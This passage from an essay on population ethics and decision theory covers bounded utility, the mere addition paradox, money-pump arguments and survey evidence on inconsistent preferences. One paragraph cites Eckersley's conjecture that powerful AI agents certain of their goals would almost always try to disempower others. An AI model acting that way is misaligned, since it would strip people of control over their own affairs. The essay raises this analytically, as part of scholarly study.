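McGee's bets were supposed to show that utility is bounded, but McGee himself found the idea implausible. He argued that if the total value of happy years is bounded, there must be some future date from which we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs point out that this assumes a Snickers bar adds the same amount of utility however happy the rest of one's life will be. They find Methuselah's case more convincing, especially in versions about saving large numbers of people from harm. They defend the Countable Sure Thing Principle for most of their paper, but admit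 that they are "not sure what to think" given what it implies in such cases.

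## The view that inconsistent preferences should be kept and the utility function given up

A person whose preferences break the axioms can try to repair her preferences, or she can keep them and accept that no utility function represents what she wants. Said Achmiz defended keeping them in an online discussion of the theorems that require bounded utility. Achmiz asked why she should choose a consistent moral system that misdescribes what she cares about over one that describes it accurately but breaks the axioms. Calling inconsistent preferences stupid requires a standard to judge them by. Her own preferences can't be that standard, because they are what is in dispute, and she may see no reason to accept one from anywhere else.

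On this view, Yudkowsky's principle that a person's preferences are not up for grabs also applies to her lack of a utility function. Achmiz accepts transitivity but says that his own preferences violate independence and continuity, and that years of reflection have not changed this. He grants that a person may want her morality to be consistent, but that is one more preference to weigh against the ones she would give up.

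One reply is that consistency requires only an ordering of possible worlds, and a person can put any world she finds acceptable at the top. That would be enough if she could pick a world directly, but most choices are between gambles. If her preferences break the axioms, every utility function will rank at least one pair of gambles differently than she does. She can then follow the function against her own judgement, or overrule it whenever they differ, in which case its purpose is unclear. The function may be quicker to consult than her preferences, which is a good reason to use it as a rough guide but not to trust it where the two differ.

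### Leaving some populations uncompared

If she gives up completeness, she still has a partial ranking, which we can describe with a set of utility functions. She prefers one gamble to another when every function in the set gives it a higher expected value, and she has no preference when the functions rank the gambles differently. Parfit's response to the mere addition paradox has this structure. It lets her keep the judgement that Z is not better than A, but she can no longer say that adding people with worthwhile lives always gives a population at least as good as the original.

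The set can contain both bounded and unbounded functions. Suppose it contains u = N and u = N / (N + 1), where N is again the number of equally good lives in billions. Both functions rank larger populations higher, so she can compare any two sure outcomes of this kind. But suppose she must choose between a billion lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million billion. Under the first function, the gamble has an expected utility of 10 and the certain billion has a utility of 1. Under the second, the gamble's expected utility is less than 0.000001 and the certain billion's utility is 0.5. Because the functions disagree, she has no preference and may take either. She can refuse Pascal's mugger for the same reason, but she can't claim that refusing is better than paying.

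*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses a standard example of a gap in preferences, the choice between a career as a clarinettist and one in law. A person may not want to judge either career at least as good as the other, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer may not settle the matter. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that reasoning of this form need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) calls the completeness axiom "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible."

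Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends building uncertainty into AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. In an impossibility theorem like Arrhenius's, n judgements form a circle, so no complete and transitive ranking satisfies them all. A partial ranking avoids the contradiction only if it leaves at least two of the comparisons open, because if all but one held, transitivity would settle the last. Parfit's solution leaves exactly two open, A against A+ and A against B. A system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one judgement, so at least one judgement has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For the single-round version of the mere addition paradox, that minimum is one in three. When the system can't decide, it could ask for human supervision,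 do nothing or choose at random, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents would do so only to those who threaten a wide range of goals.

### Rankings that run in a circle

On Temkin's view, different features matter in different comparisons, so a person can compare all the populations and keep every judgement in the mere addition paradox except transitivity. When she compares A with A+, it matters that the extra people have worthwhile lives and harm no one. When she compares A+ with B, equality and the gains to the worse off matter. When she compares A with Z, the loss of everything excellent matters. Each judgement can be correct even though together they form a cycle.

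Temkin has also argued from pains within a single life. It seems better to suffer a severe pain than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. A series of such comparisons leads from two years of torture to a very long life with one extra mosquito bite a month. Each step seems worse than the one before, yet almost anyone would choose the mosquito bites over the torture. The example doesn't involve population size, so a theory that solves only the population paradoxes won't resolve this inconsistency.

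Pairwise comparisons like these don't determine what she should choose when all the options are available. If she may never choose an option when she prefers another, a circle of preferences leaves her with nothing to choose. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes a more lenient rule. It excludes an option X only if she prefers some other option both to X and to everything she prefers X to. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The only option she prefers to A is C, and she doesn't prefer C to B, so the rule permits A. By the same reasoning it permits B and C. She may therefore choose any of the three, but her preferences don't help her decide which.

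### Giving some goods absolute priority

A person who gives up only continuity can keep a complete and transitive ranking, as Maggie does with the aquarium and the park. She gives each outcome two numbers and uses the second only to break ties.

For example, let the first number be the total welfare of everyone at 50 or above, and the second the total welfare of everyone. A and A+ both score 100,000 on the first number, because the extra people in A+ are at 40, but A+ has a higher second number and is therefore better. B scores 160,000 on the first number and is better still. The chain of improvements continues until there are 8,000 people at 51.2. The next round adds 8,000 people at about 20 and then levels everyone out at about 41, which reduces the first number to zero. She rejects that step and ranks Z below A however many people Z contains.

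This lets her keep mere addition, transitivity and the judgement against Z. But she has to call one levelling a change for the worse, although it raises average welfare and removes all inequality. The line at 50 is also hard to defend, because one person just above it outweighs any number of people just below it.

She applies the same priority to gambles. Achmiz, for example, would prefer that chickens not die, but he would accept the deaths of any number of them to avoid any probability of his grandmother's death. Critics replied that almost everything a person does slightly affects his grandmother's chances of survival, so he would never pay attention to the chickens. Achmiz answered that the chickens would matter after her death, and that nobody can estimate such small probabilities anyway. But someone who gives priority to excellent lives in general can't use the first answer, since there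 will nearly always be some chance of affecting one. The priority also doesn't protect her from Pascal's mugger, because if he threatens enough excellent lives, giving in to him will score better on the first number.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Someone can also keep an unbounded scale of value and treat every probability below some threshold as zero. If her threshold is one in a million, she can dismiss any threat from the mugger that is less likely than that, whatever number he names.

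Her ranking of sure outcomes does not change, so if she held the total view before, she still does, and she still ranks Z above A. She also keeps the judgement that long shots aren't worth taking. In the series of swaps that multiply the number of lives by 10 and the probability by 0.99, she accepts the first 1,374 and refuses the next, which would lower the probability from just above one in a million to just below it. Refusing that swap makes her preferences timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

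The policy breaks independence. If she would rather save a life than not, independence requires her to prefer a one-in-two-million chance of saving it to no chance, but she treats the two as equally good. The policy also breaks continuity, because the value of a gamble jumps when a probability crosses the threshold.

Small risks also add up. She sees nothing wrong with an act that has a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone, yet if she performs it two million times, she will probably kill at least one person. And she has to decide what counts as a single outcome. Suppose a lottery will save exactly one of ten million people. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance of being saved, so if she treats each rescue as a separate outcome, she ignores them all, even though one person is certain to be saved. She can avoid this by grouping the outcomes by the number of survivors, but then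 her choices depend on the grouping.

### Paying to go in a circle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't imply that any of these people are irrational. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that this theorem and Savage's are about which preferences a utility function can represent, not whether people can be exploited. The money pump is meant to supply the missing argument for irrationality.

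*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a newly hired professor in 1955 and three possible contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth taking a little less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She then has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

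Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates this argument's claim that someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited from its claim that this makes her irrational. Critics have disputed both. He also notes that the standard argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone may be indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, but still prefer three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity, but she has no reason to pay to swap cups she finds equally good. Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases by building gambles out of the options.

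### Planning ahead and refusing to trade

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the professor loses money only if she treats every trade as her last, and suggests that she look at the whole tree of possible trades first. She would then see that if she accepts B, she will pay to return to A. The second trade would therefore leave her with A and less money, which is worse than C. So she accepts the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers.

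But the dean can change the order of his offers. He first offers to leave her with A for $20. If she declines, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she declines that, to swap A for C. She knows that she would accept C at the end, so at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A by enough to cover the fee, she pays, even though she could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers. Gustafsson (2024) argues in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* that planning ahead can't stop every such pump.

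She could resolve at the start to decline every offer, but at the last one she would have to turn down C even though she prefers it to A. Gustafsson considers several accounts of how she might do this and rejects them all. If she sticks to the plan against her preference, she chooses what she regards as worse. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she avoids the problem only by giving up her cyclic preferences. A wish not to be exploited doesn't help either, because taking C for free isn't exploitation.

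These objections assume that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still available. Someone who thinks that having a sensible plan is itself a reason to follow it will disagree. But she needs to explain why she should still follow it when she would now rather abandon it.

A person who ignores small probabilities faces a similar problem. Suppose she ignores any probability below one in a million, and has a 1% chance of getting to choose between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a trillion. If she gets the choice, she will take the gamble, because its probability is above her threshold. Beforehand, though, the gamble's overall probability is only one in ten million, so she ignores it and prefers a plan to save the single life. She will therefore pay a dollar to commit herself to that plan, even though she could follow it for free.

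Preferences that give one good absolute priority are harder to exploit. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. She will pay a fixed fee to remove even the smallest risk of death. This is close to paying for nothing, but she does reduce a risk she cares about. Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument." Anyone who accepts fanaticism already accepts paying for tiny changes in probability.

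### Pumping someone whose preferences have gaps

Suppose a lawyer has no preference between her job and one as a clarinettist, or between the clarinet job and her own job at $20 less. She could swap law for the clarinet, then swap the clarinet for the lower-paid law job, and end up $20 worse off. But she doesn't have to make either swap, so someone trying to exploit her might trade her one job for the other and never get any money.

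To build a pump that she can't rationally avoid, Gustafsson needs further assumptions. One is that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives a small loss on the other. Another is a rule of precaution that forbids her to pass up an option if doing so leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to the original. He also assumes, as before, that past offers don't matter.

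With these in place, the exploiter makes four offers in order, and each new offer comes only if she declines the one before:

1. Pay $20 and keep the law job.
2. Pay $40 and keep the law job.
3. Swap the law job for the clarinet job.
4. Swap the law job for the clarinet job at $20 less.

At the fourth offer she might do either, since she has no preference. She would then risk ending up with the lower-paid clarinet job, so precaution requires her to accept the better one at the third offer. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the clarinet job and the law job at a cost of $40, and again might take either. So at the first offer precaution requires her to pay $20 for a job she could have kept for free.

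She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She won't pay $40 after declining to pay $20, or take the worse clarinet job after declining the better one. She can therefore safely decline every offer and, unlike the professor who refuses C, never has to choose against a preference. Gustafsson objects that the better clarinet job is gone by the fourth offer, so taking the worse one then isn't irrational. He also thinks the precaution applies even if she is certain she wouldn't take the worse job. That is hard to accept, because if she knows she will keep to her rule, passing up the better job exposes her to no risk.

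*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the difference between a gap in her preferences and a merely unsettled preference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C but has no definite preference between A and C. If this is a real gap, nothing requires her to trade A for C, so an exploiter can't rely on her doing so. If instead it is indeterminate which she prefers, every way of settling the matter that doesn't rank A above C makes her preferences intransitive, and an exploiter can design a money pump for each one.

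### Whether exploitation shows irrationality

Some apparent cycles disappear when we describe the options more fully. One of Gustafsson's examples is a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, prefers Rome to mountaineering, and prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when she could go mountaineering would be cowardly. Being at home as a coward is a different outcome from being at home, so her preferences are not cyclic. If any redescription were allowed, no pattern of choices would be inconsistent, so Gustafsson proposes that outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Temkin's defenders could likewise treat A as a different outcome when Z is the alternative, but then his examples would no longer violate transitivity.

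Another reply to the money-pump argument is that people with inconsistent preferences hardly ever meet an exploiter with the right offers. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. But that makes the argument less practical than it first seemed. It now depends on the claim that her preferences are already faulty if they could lose her money in some possible situation, even if she never faces that situation.

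A critic may add that the argument proves too much, since even someone who simply prefers more money seems open to exploitation. An endless series of trades, like McGee's bets, can offer her a gain each time and still leave her with a loss if she accepts them all. Gustafsson answers that if rationality required her to accept every trade, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first, so rationality can't require it. If he is right, such a series is poor evidence against anyone's preferences.

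Achmiz asked what standard could show that preferences are faulty if it doesn't come from the preferences themselves. The professor's own preferences provide a standard, because she wants to keep her money but pays $20 for nothing. The lawyer also wants to keep her money, but her preferences allow her to decline all four offers. Only the rule of precaution requires her to pay, and she can ask why she should accept it.

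## Whether people really hold inconsistent preferences, and whether reflection repairs them

The impossibility theorems show that certain judgements about populations can't all be true, but not that any one person believes them all. Most people have never thought about these questions, and some might reject one of the judgements as soon as they heard it.

Suppose a survey finds that most respondents rank population A+ above A, most rank B above A+, and most rank A above B. At least four things could produce this result.

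Some inconsistent answers come from *noise*. Respondents misread questions, lose concentration or can't decide, and would answer differently if asked again. Others come from *framing*, where the answer depends on the wording. A person may approve of adding 1,000 happy people to a population but prefer the smaller population when she sees the two side by side.

The result could also come from *disagreement*. If a third of respondents rank the populations B, A+, A from best to worst, a third rank them A+, A, B, and a third rank them A, B, A+, then two thirds of the sample make each of the three judgements, but no respondent contradicts herself. Finally, the result could come from *stable conflict*, in which one person makes all three judgements and still makes them a week later, however the questions are worded.

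Only a stable conflict within one person's preferences directly supports the claim that people have no utility function to preserve. Someone who answers noisily may have consistent preferences but express them badly, and people who disagree with each other may each have a utility function. Framing effects are harder to classify. Someone whose answer depends on the wording may have no settled preference. Her preferences would then be incomplete rather than contradictory, but they still wouldn't fix a single utility function.

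### Circular choices between gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals violate transitivity is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling by 25 cents and the chance of winning rising by 1/24 at each step. He expected people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and take the better odds. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight whose choices in a preliminary session had leaned this way, and had each of them choose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight made the circular choices he expected.

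Tversky repeated the questions because people often choose X over Y on one occasion and Y over X on another. He counted a student as preferring X if she chose it at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, object that this rule can make consistent people look inconsistent. Suppose a woman ranks three gambles X > Y > Z on a third of days, Y > Z > X on another third, and Z > X > Y on the rest. Two thirds of the time she chooses X over Y, and she chooses Y over Z and Z over X equally often. By Tversky's rule her preferences are circular, but on any given day they are transitive.

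A better test uses the fact that a transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the preferences X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If all her choices come from transitive rankings, the probabilities of those three choices can't add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. Someone who really had circular preferences and made a mistake one time in ten would have a total of 2.7. Regenwetter and other colleagues found in 2006 that Tversky's data stay within the limit. In 2011 they reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that many of the results fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

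Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported his findings but that later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. According to *Risky decision making*, several recent attempts failed to reproduce his pattern.

The evidence for circular preferences is therefore weak, but the evidence against them isn't strong either. A mixture of rankings can fit a lot of data because it can contain any number of them. A person whose ranking changes daily also has no single utility function, unless the changes are only random variation around stable values. Tversky's circle depended on people ignoring small differences when a few dollars were at stake. The judgements in the mere addition paradox don't depend on overlooking anything, so people who avoid Tversky's circle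 could still make the conflicting judgements in the paradox.

### How far choices depart from a utility function

Economists can measure how inconsistent someone's choices are, as well as test whether they are transitive. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman divides 100 tokens between two accounts, X and Y, knowing that a coin toss will decide which one pays out. At first, each dollar in X costs 1 token and each dollar in Y costs 2, and she buys $20 in X and $40 in Y. Then the prices swap, and she buys $40 in X and $20 in Y.

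Each of these purchases uses all 100 tokens, but each time she could have made the other purchase for only 80. If she always prefers more money to less, no utility function fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we suppose she had only 80% of her budget each time, so her index is 0.8. Someone whose choices need no such adjustment has an index of 1.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used choices of this kind in a large field experiment. Consistency varied widely within and between social groups. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more household wealth, and the relationship held after controlling for other differences between participants. In the 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues report that people with high incomes and more education were more consistent than those with low incomes and less education.

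People who chose less consistently tended to be poorer, which suggests that many of the inconsistencies were mistakes. It would be odd for them to be poorer if their choices reflected something they valued that the test ignores. But the finding is a correlation, and richer people may just have more practice at dividing money between accounts.

A high score means only that some utility function over combinations of the two accounts fits the choices. The person may still violate independence, so someone with preferences like those of Allais's subjects could score 1. A result that goes back to Rose (1958) also implies that with only two goods, every circle of choices contains a direct reversal between two options, like the one in the example. Experiments therefore need at least three accounts to detect a person who is consistent about every pair but circular over three or more options, which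 is the pattern in the mere addition paradox.

Researchers have also applied such measures outside the laboratory. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares experimental choices with supermarket purchases, using monthly totals for 1,055 consumers. One of its measures is a money pump index, the share of a person's spending that an exploiter could extract. In the example, a person makes two purchases of 100 tokens each, at different prices. An exploiter could buy one of them, $40 in X and $20 in Y, for 80 tokens at the first prices and sell it to her for 100 at the second. He could do the same with her other purchase, gaining 40 of the 200 tokens she spends, so her index is 20%. Most consumers never face such an exploiter, but the index measures how inconsistent their choices are, whereas money-pump arguments treat inconsistency as all or nothing.

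### Valuing birds and lives as the numbers grow

Unlike those experiments, the classic 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues concerned benefits to others. It asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call it scope insensitivity when people value a benefit almost the same however many individuals it reaches.

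Nobody gave both the first and the last of these answers. Someone who did would be valuing the additional 198,000 birds at $8, a tenth of what she would pay for the first 2,000. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, note that people respond this way "at least in separate evaluation", when they see only one of the numbers. A respondent who reads only about 20,000 birds has nothing to compare them with and may not know whether that is a lot. If she would pay much more for 200,000 after seeing all three numbers, her answer depends on the framing.

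Willingness to pay is also an awkward measure of value. A person who cares about every bird equally and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, which many people can't afford. Limited budgets explain why the amounts people offer don't rise a hundredfold, but not why they hardly rise at all.

People can be insensitive to numbers even when no money is involved. Daniel Bartels found in 2006 that participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. They seemed to respond to the proportion saved, even though this meant saving five fewer people. The tendency weakened when they reflected, so part of it was probably a mistake by their own standards.

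Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between civilisations that differed only in size. The larger civilisation always had ten times as many people, and participants had to accept that both had several Earth-like planets and no problems with overpopulation. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

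| Comparison | Happy civilisations | Unhappy civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

As the numbers grew, people cared less about having more happy people, and eventually slightly preferred having fewer. With unhappy people, the preference for a smaller population became stronger.

Each participant made all three comparisons, so the pattern can't come from asking different groups about different sizes. But the pattern is consistent, because someone can prefer 10,000 happy people to 1,000, and one billion to ten billion, if she thinks the ideal size is somewhere in between. When the researchers asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million. Preferring an ideal size contradicts the total view, but a utility function that rises up to that size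 and then falls can represent the preference.

It also may not reflect what participants think about happy lives, since several mentioned overcrowding in their comments despite the instructions. Participants also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation for the comparison of one billion with ten billion happy people was 2 points on a 7-point scale, so a mean just below 4 doesn't show that the typical person was nearly indifferent.

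### Averages, totals and mere addition

Other studies by Caviola and colleagues come closer to the population paradoxes. In one, 825 participants compared civilisations with the same total happiness, such as 4,000 people with happiness levels of 60 and 6,000 with levels of 40, on a scale from −100 to 100. They clearly preferred the higher average. Only 47% realised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the check questions correctly had the same preference, so bad arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result.

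In two further studies, the alternatives differed in both average and total. Half the participants were asked to follow their first reaction, and the other half to "think long and hard". The table gives the mean answers about happy people on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 is the strongest preference for a population of 1,000 people at 100, a 4 means the two populations are equally good, and a 7 is the strongest preference for the alternative. The first five rows come from a group of 213 people and the last three from a different group of 237.

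| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |

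People were willing to trade some average happiness for a larger population, but only up to a point. When the larger population's average happiness was 50, it hardly mattered whether it contained 100,000 people or a billion. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people have a minimum acceptable average, somewhere above 50, and that no increase in numbers can make up for falling below it.

The last three rows test the first step of the mere addition paradox, the claim that adding people with worthwhile lives doesn't make things worse. These participants tended to disagree with it. In their first reactions, they preferred the original 1,000 people to the same people plus another 1,000 at 50 or at 10. Anyone with this preference rejects a premise of the paradox, so the paradox doesn't show that their preferences are inconsistent.

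She may have other problems, though. The researchers asked 245 more participants to compare 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with the same people plus another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10. Participants tended to prefer the larger population, even when the extra people were at −90. Adding those people raises the average but puts 1,000 more people in agony.

Few people accept that as a general principle. After making the comparisons, the same participants said whether it is good or bad for new people to come into existence who are happy or unhappy, but less intensely so than the current average. They generally said it was good if the new people were happy and bad if they were unhappy. Among those who had compared happy populations, 27% gave an abstract answer consistent with judging populations by their total happiness, but concrete answers that, taken together, were consistent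 with judging them by their average. The corresponding figure for unhappy populations was 35%. In all, about 150 of the 482 participants gave answers that conflicted in this way.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to finding conflict within a person, but it doesn't establish that the conflict is stable. Each person answered on one occasion, and the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. The questions also differed, since one was about new people coming into existence and the other compared two complete civilisations. Caviola and colleagues think people may judge only the newcomers in the first case and the whole population in the second. If so, a participant who noticed this might decide that one of the questions had misled her.

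### One person with two principles, or two people with one each

Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people combine concern for averages with concern for totals. One of their reasons is that few participants chose the ends of the scale. When the extra people were at 10 or −10, 40% gave the answer most favourable to the average and 7% gave the answer most favourable to the total. But the average view only implies that one population is better, not that it is much better, so someone who holds it can answer 2 or 3 without compromising with the total view.

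Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, looked at individuals instead. In each of 22 scenarios, 115 British adults divided resources between two groups, which determined how healthy the people in each group would be. In 12 of the scenarios, one group would not exist unless the participant chose to create it. Allowing for mistakes in the choices, the researchers estimated how much each participant disliked inequality, whether she cared about average or total welfare, and how healthy people had to be before she counted their existence as an improvement.

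Of the 79 people in the final analysis, 63% maximised total welfare, 22% maximised average welfare, and only 15% mixed the two aims. This suggests that the conflict between these aims is mostly a disagreement between people rather than an inconsistency within individuals.

But the method assumes that everyone has consistent values and treats any choice that doesn't fit as error, even if it reflects a stable contradiction. The researchers also excluded 36 of the 115 participants because the formula predicted at least some of their choices no better than chance. Some were probably careless, but others may have had firm views that no formula of this kind could fit, and the argument from inconsistency is about people like them.

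The researchers calculated "total" health after allowing for inequality and minimum health levels, so this term also needs careful interpretation. They used their estimates to predict choices between three people with health of 40, 60 and 50 and the same three plus a fourth at 10. The fourth person raises the simple sum of health from 150 to 160, but they predicted that none of the 79 participants would choose that option. This looks like another rejection of mere addition, although some participants may have thought a life at 10 was not worth living, since 0 on the scale was the worst health they could imagine.

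### Weighing suffering against happiness

When people weigh suffering against happiness, their answers depend heavily on the question. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 participants about a world of 1,000 people. One group imagined that each person was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, and said what percentage of people must be happy for the world to be better than no world. The other group imagined that everyone was extremely happy some of the time and extremely unhappy the rest, and said what percentage of the time people must be happy. The mean answer was about 75% in both groups, or three times as much happiness as unhappiness.

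Participants might have thought torture, the example of extreme unhappiness, was more intense than falling in love, the example of extreme happiness. So another 278 people considered mild experiences, after agreeing that the good and bad ones were exactly equally intense. The group that judged populations still wanted 62% of people to be happy on average, though the most common answer was 51%.

The difference between happiness and suffering vanished when 157 participants considered adding one person to a million people with neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.08, each about one point from the midpoint. These ratings also count against the Intuition of Neutrality, on which adding a happy person makes the world no better. In a separate survey, Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry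 of Population Ethics*, asked about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought that the child's happiness and suffering would both be relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone would be.

People gave far more extreme answers when asked about acting. In preliminary work by Caviola and colleagues, people said what ratio of happy to unhappy lives would make them willing to press a button that creates a new world. The average was roughly 100 to 1, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*.

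These answers needn't all conflict. Someone can think a world is better than nothing and still refuse to be responsible for the misery in it. But some combinations are hard to reconcile. Suppose a person thinks that each happy life adds as much value as an equally intense unhappy life takes away, regardless of who else exists. If she builds up a world of 55 happy people and 45 unhappy ones, the happy lives add more value than the unhappy ones take away. If she also thinks that a world where fewer than 62% of people are happy is worse than an empty one, she has to say she made the world worse by adding these people. No participant answered both questions, so nobody knows how many people hold both views.

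Participants may also have been considering more than the added person. In a discussion of the research, *The psychology of population ethics*, one reader remarked that it is very hard to stop people thinking about a new life's effects on parents and society. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers suspects that people's views about adding lives depend on which other populations are available, and that they may judge additions differently when the choice would let them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. That would resemble Temkin's view that different features matter in different comparisons. If Bruers is right, a survey would have to include the whole paradox to find out what people think about any part of it.

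### What people do when they reflect

In every comparison in the table with 1,000 people at 100, participants who reflected gave the larger population a higher score than those who didn't. Reflection moved people closer to the total view, but they still preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50. In the mere addition case, they had no clear preference about adding people at 50 and still preferred not to add people at 10.

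The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in answers in each study, and in the mere addition study it was not statistically significant for unhappy populations taken alone. Separate groups gave the first reactions and the reflective answers, so the experiments did not test whether reflection changed any individual's mind. The reflective group also read a warning not to follow their gut reaction "blindly", which may have suggested to some that the obvious answer was wrong.

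Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested directly whether people revise choices that break axioms they endorse. They studied 224 people in a laboratory at Ohio State University and 500 people in a shorter online experiment. In the laboratory, participants first reported, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke an axiom that a participant had selected, the experimenters pointed this out and let the participant reconsider.

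Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. An earlier version of *When Choices are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2019) makes the stronger claim that a majority did so, and that most violations in the sample were therefore mistakes. If that is right, much of the apparent inconsistency in choices between lotteries is noise or confusion that people correct when they see it.

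However, people may have endorsed the axioms too easily. In one table in the online appendix, 60% of participants selected all six axioms. The experimenters had included control axioms to see whether people would approve of any rule that sounded reasonable, and about a third of those who selected all six axioms also selected at least one control. A participant who has just said she wants to follow a rule may also feel some pressure to stick to it, even if she would otherwise have given it up on reflection.

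In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) studied reflective equilibrium in population ethics. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting her judgements and principles until they agree. The study had 543 participants endorse general principles about populations, judge particular cases, and then face any conflicts between the two. As the title indicates, participants tended to keep their judgements about cases and revise their principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck found the reverse with lotteries. One possible reason for the difference is that people care more about whether a population is miserable than about which of two lotteries they end up with.

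The clearest examples of conflict that survives reflection come from people who have thought about these problems for a long time, such as Achmiz and Temkin. But people who write about paradoxes are not a random sample, and they may find it harder to revise a position they have defended in public.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have the same people judge every step of a population paradox. For the mere addition paradox, each participant would compare the original population with the enlarged one, the enlarged one with the levelled one, and the levelled one with the original. Participants would also need the option of saying that they can't compare two populations, since a forced choice could make a gap in their preferences look like a contradiction.

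She would also have to answer more than once. Suppose a person ranks the levelled population first, the enlarged one second and the original last, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Although her preferences are perfectly consistent, her three answers will form a circle

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

of the time. In a sample of 1,000 such people, about 90 would seem to have circular preferences. If they answered again a week later and their errors were independent, only about seven would give the same circle twice. Changing the wording between sessions, from adding people to comparing two separate populations, would identify those whose answers depend on the framing.

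The experimenters would then show the remaining participants their three judgements, explain why they conflict, and let them change any judgement, give up transitivity, or leave everything as it is. The explanation shouldn't hint that any of these responses is right. A control group should answer the questions again without seeing the conflict, because some people will change their answers anyway. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, used a similar design for incomes, asking a randomly chosen half of their sample to resolve inconsistencies between their principles and their choices. A final session some months later would show whether the revisions last.

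If most people dropped one judgement and didn't return to it, their earlier answers would look like mistakes about what they value, and correcting such mistakes is compatible with Yudkowsky's principle. If they kept all three judgements after understanding the conflict, that would provide the evidence required for the argument from inconsistency. If they dropped whichever judgement the experimenters mentioned last, their rankings would become consistent but would depend on the order of the questions.

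## Whether inconsistency leaves the choice of utility function open

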